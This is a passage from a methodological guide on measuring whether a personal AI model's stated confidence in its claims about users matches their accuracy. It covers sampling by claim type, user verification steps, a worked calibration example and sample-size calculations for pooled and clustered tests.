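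1. **Sample claims by kind.** Draw at random from the claims the assistant has made or relied on, taking a set number of stated facts, recorded facts, inferences and guesses. Include some claims that it withheld, because otherwise the test has the selective labels problem of fraud scoring. To get an overall figure later, weight each kind by how common it is in ordinary use.

2. **Save the confidence first.** Before contacting the user, store the exact wording of the claim, its confidence, its sources, the date and the version of the model. Keep the confidence hidden from the user, and remove words such as "may" from the claim.

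3. **Ask the user before showing any evidence.** Use an open question where possible. "Where did you stay in Porto?" reveals more than "You stayed at the Ribeira, didn't you?" For tastes and motives, which are harder to ask about openly, mix in some claims with no evidence behind them. If users accept most of those too, their agreement with the real claims means little.

4. **Then check the records.** Go by the records for dates and bookings, and by the user for tastes and motives. Record two results for each claim, whether the source supports it and whether it is true today. An address can pass the first check and fail the second. If neither the user nor the records can settle a claim, mark it "unresolved" instead of counting it as right.

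5. **Include absent and outdated facts.** Ask users for a few things that have never come up in their chats or mail, and search the data to make sure. Write questions about them that mention familiar people, so that the names don't give the answer away. Add some facts that have changed, using all three of STALE's approaches. Report made-up answers and wrong refusals separately, as REMORA's protocol does.

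6. **Report each kind of claim separately.** Give the number of claims, average confidence, accuracy, Brier score, and the number of wrong claims at the highest confidence levels. Also give the number that users didn't answer or couldn't settle.

Suppose a developer follows these steps with an assistant that gives every claim 85% confidence, and checks 250 claims of each kind. The results might look like this:

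| Kind of claim | Confidence | Accuracy | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | 85% | 96% | ±2.4 |
| Recorded fact | 85% | 92% | ±3.4 |
| Inference | 85% | 80% | ±5.0 |
| Guess | 85% | 72% | ±5.6 |
| All 1,000 | 85% | 85% | ±2.2 |

The assistant is too cautious about what users have told it and too sure of its guesses, even though the last row looks perfect. The margins of error are too small for chance to explain either problem.

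The developer should repeat the test after changing the underlying model, and again once users have longer histories. Spencer's results show that a system can look good at three weeks and worse at nine.

### How many claims a test needs

The number of claims needed to estimate accuracy within a given margin is approximately

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the expected accuracy, *d* is the margin either side, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To place an accuracy of about 80% within five percentage points:

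n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246

That is for one group of claims with similar confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

| Expected accuracy | Margin, in percentage points | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±10 | 62 |
| 80% | ±5 | 246 |
| 80% | ±2 | 1,537 |
| 95% | ±2 | 457 |
| 99% | ±0.5 | 1,522 |

One user can't check enough claims quickly. At one claim a day, filling a single group of about 240 claims would take eight months, and after the first 20 claims the margin of error would still be about 18 percentage points either way. Four kinds of claim at five levels of confidence make 20 groups, which would take more than 13 years to fill, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

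The developer therefore has to combine results from many users, which brings in another problem. The formula assumes that the claims are independent, but claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. If the assistant mistakes a shared mailbox for the user's own, dozens of claims may fail for that one reason. A common adjustment multiplies the number of claims by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

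where *m* is the number of claims per user and *ρ* measures how strongly the results for one user go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ is 0.1 and each user checks 20 claims, the developer needs 714 claims instead of 246, from 36 users. If each user checks only five, 345 claims from 69 users are enough. Asking more people fewer questions gives more information for the same total effort, and is less of a nuisance for each of them.

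Repeating a question adds even less information. Spencer's 972 answers per system came from 108 questions about six people. Spencer warns that neither repeated runs nor questions about the same user are independent, so putting 972 into the formula would make the results look far more precise than they are.

Correcting a confidence score can take fewer claims than checking it, because Platt scaling uses claims from every confidence level at once. The developer still needs a couple of hundred fresh claims from a group to confirm that the corrected score is accurate for that group.

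A user's corrections can fix individual claims immediately and, over time, adjust the confidence of other claims about that user. One way to make this adjustment is to count the accuracy across all users as a set number of earlier claims. Suppose 80% of inferences are right across all users, and the developer counts this as 100 claims. If a new user then marks five out of ten inferences as right, the estimate for that user becomes (80 + 5)/(100 + 10), or about 77%. If 50 out of 100 are right, it falls to 65%. The number of claims to use depends on how much users differ, which the developer can estimate from the pooled test.

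For the most serious claims, a test with no errors may still be too small to show that the assistant is accurate enough. In the earlier example, the assistant needed to ask about an allergy whenever the chance of error was above 1%. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent claims with no errors. One user has too few allergies for such a test, but a hundred users could provide enough claims by checking three each.
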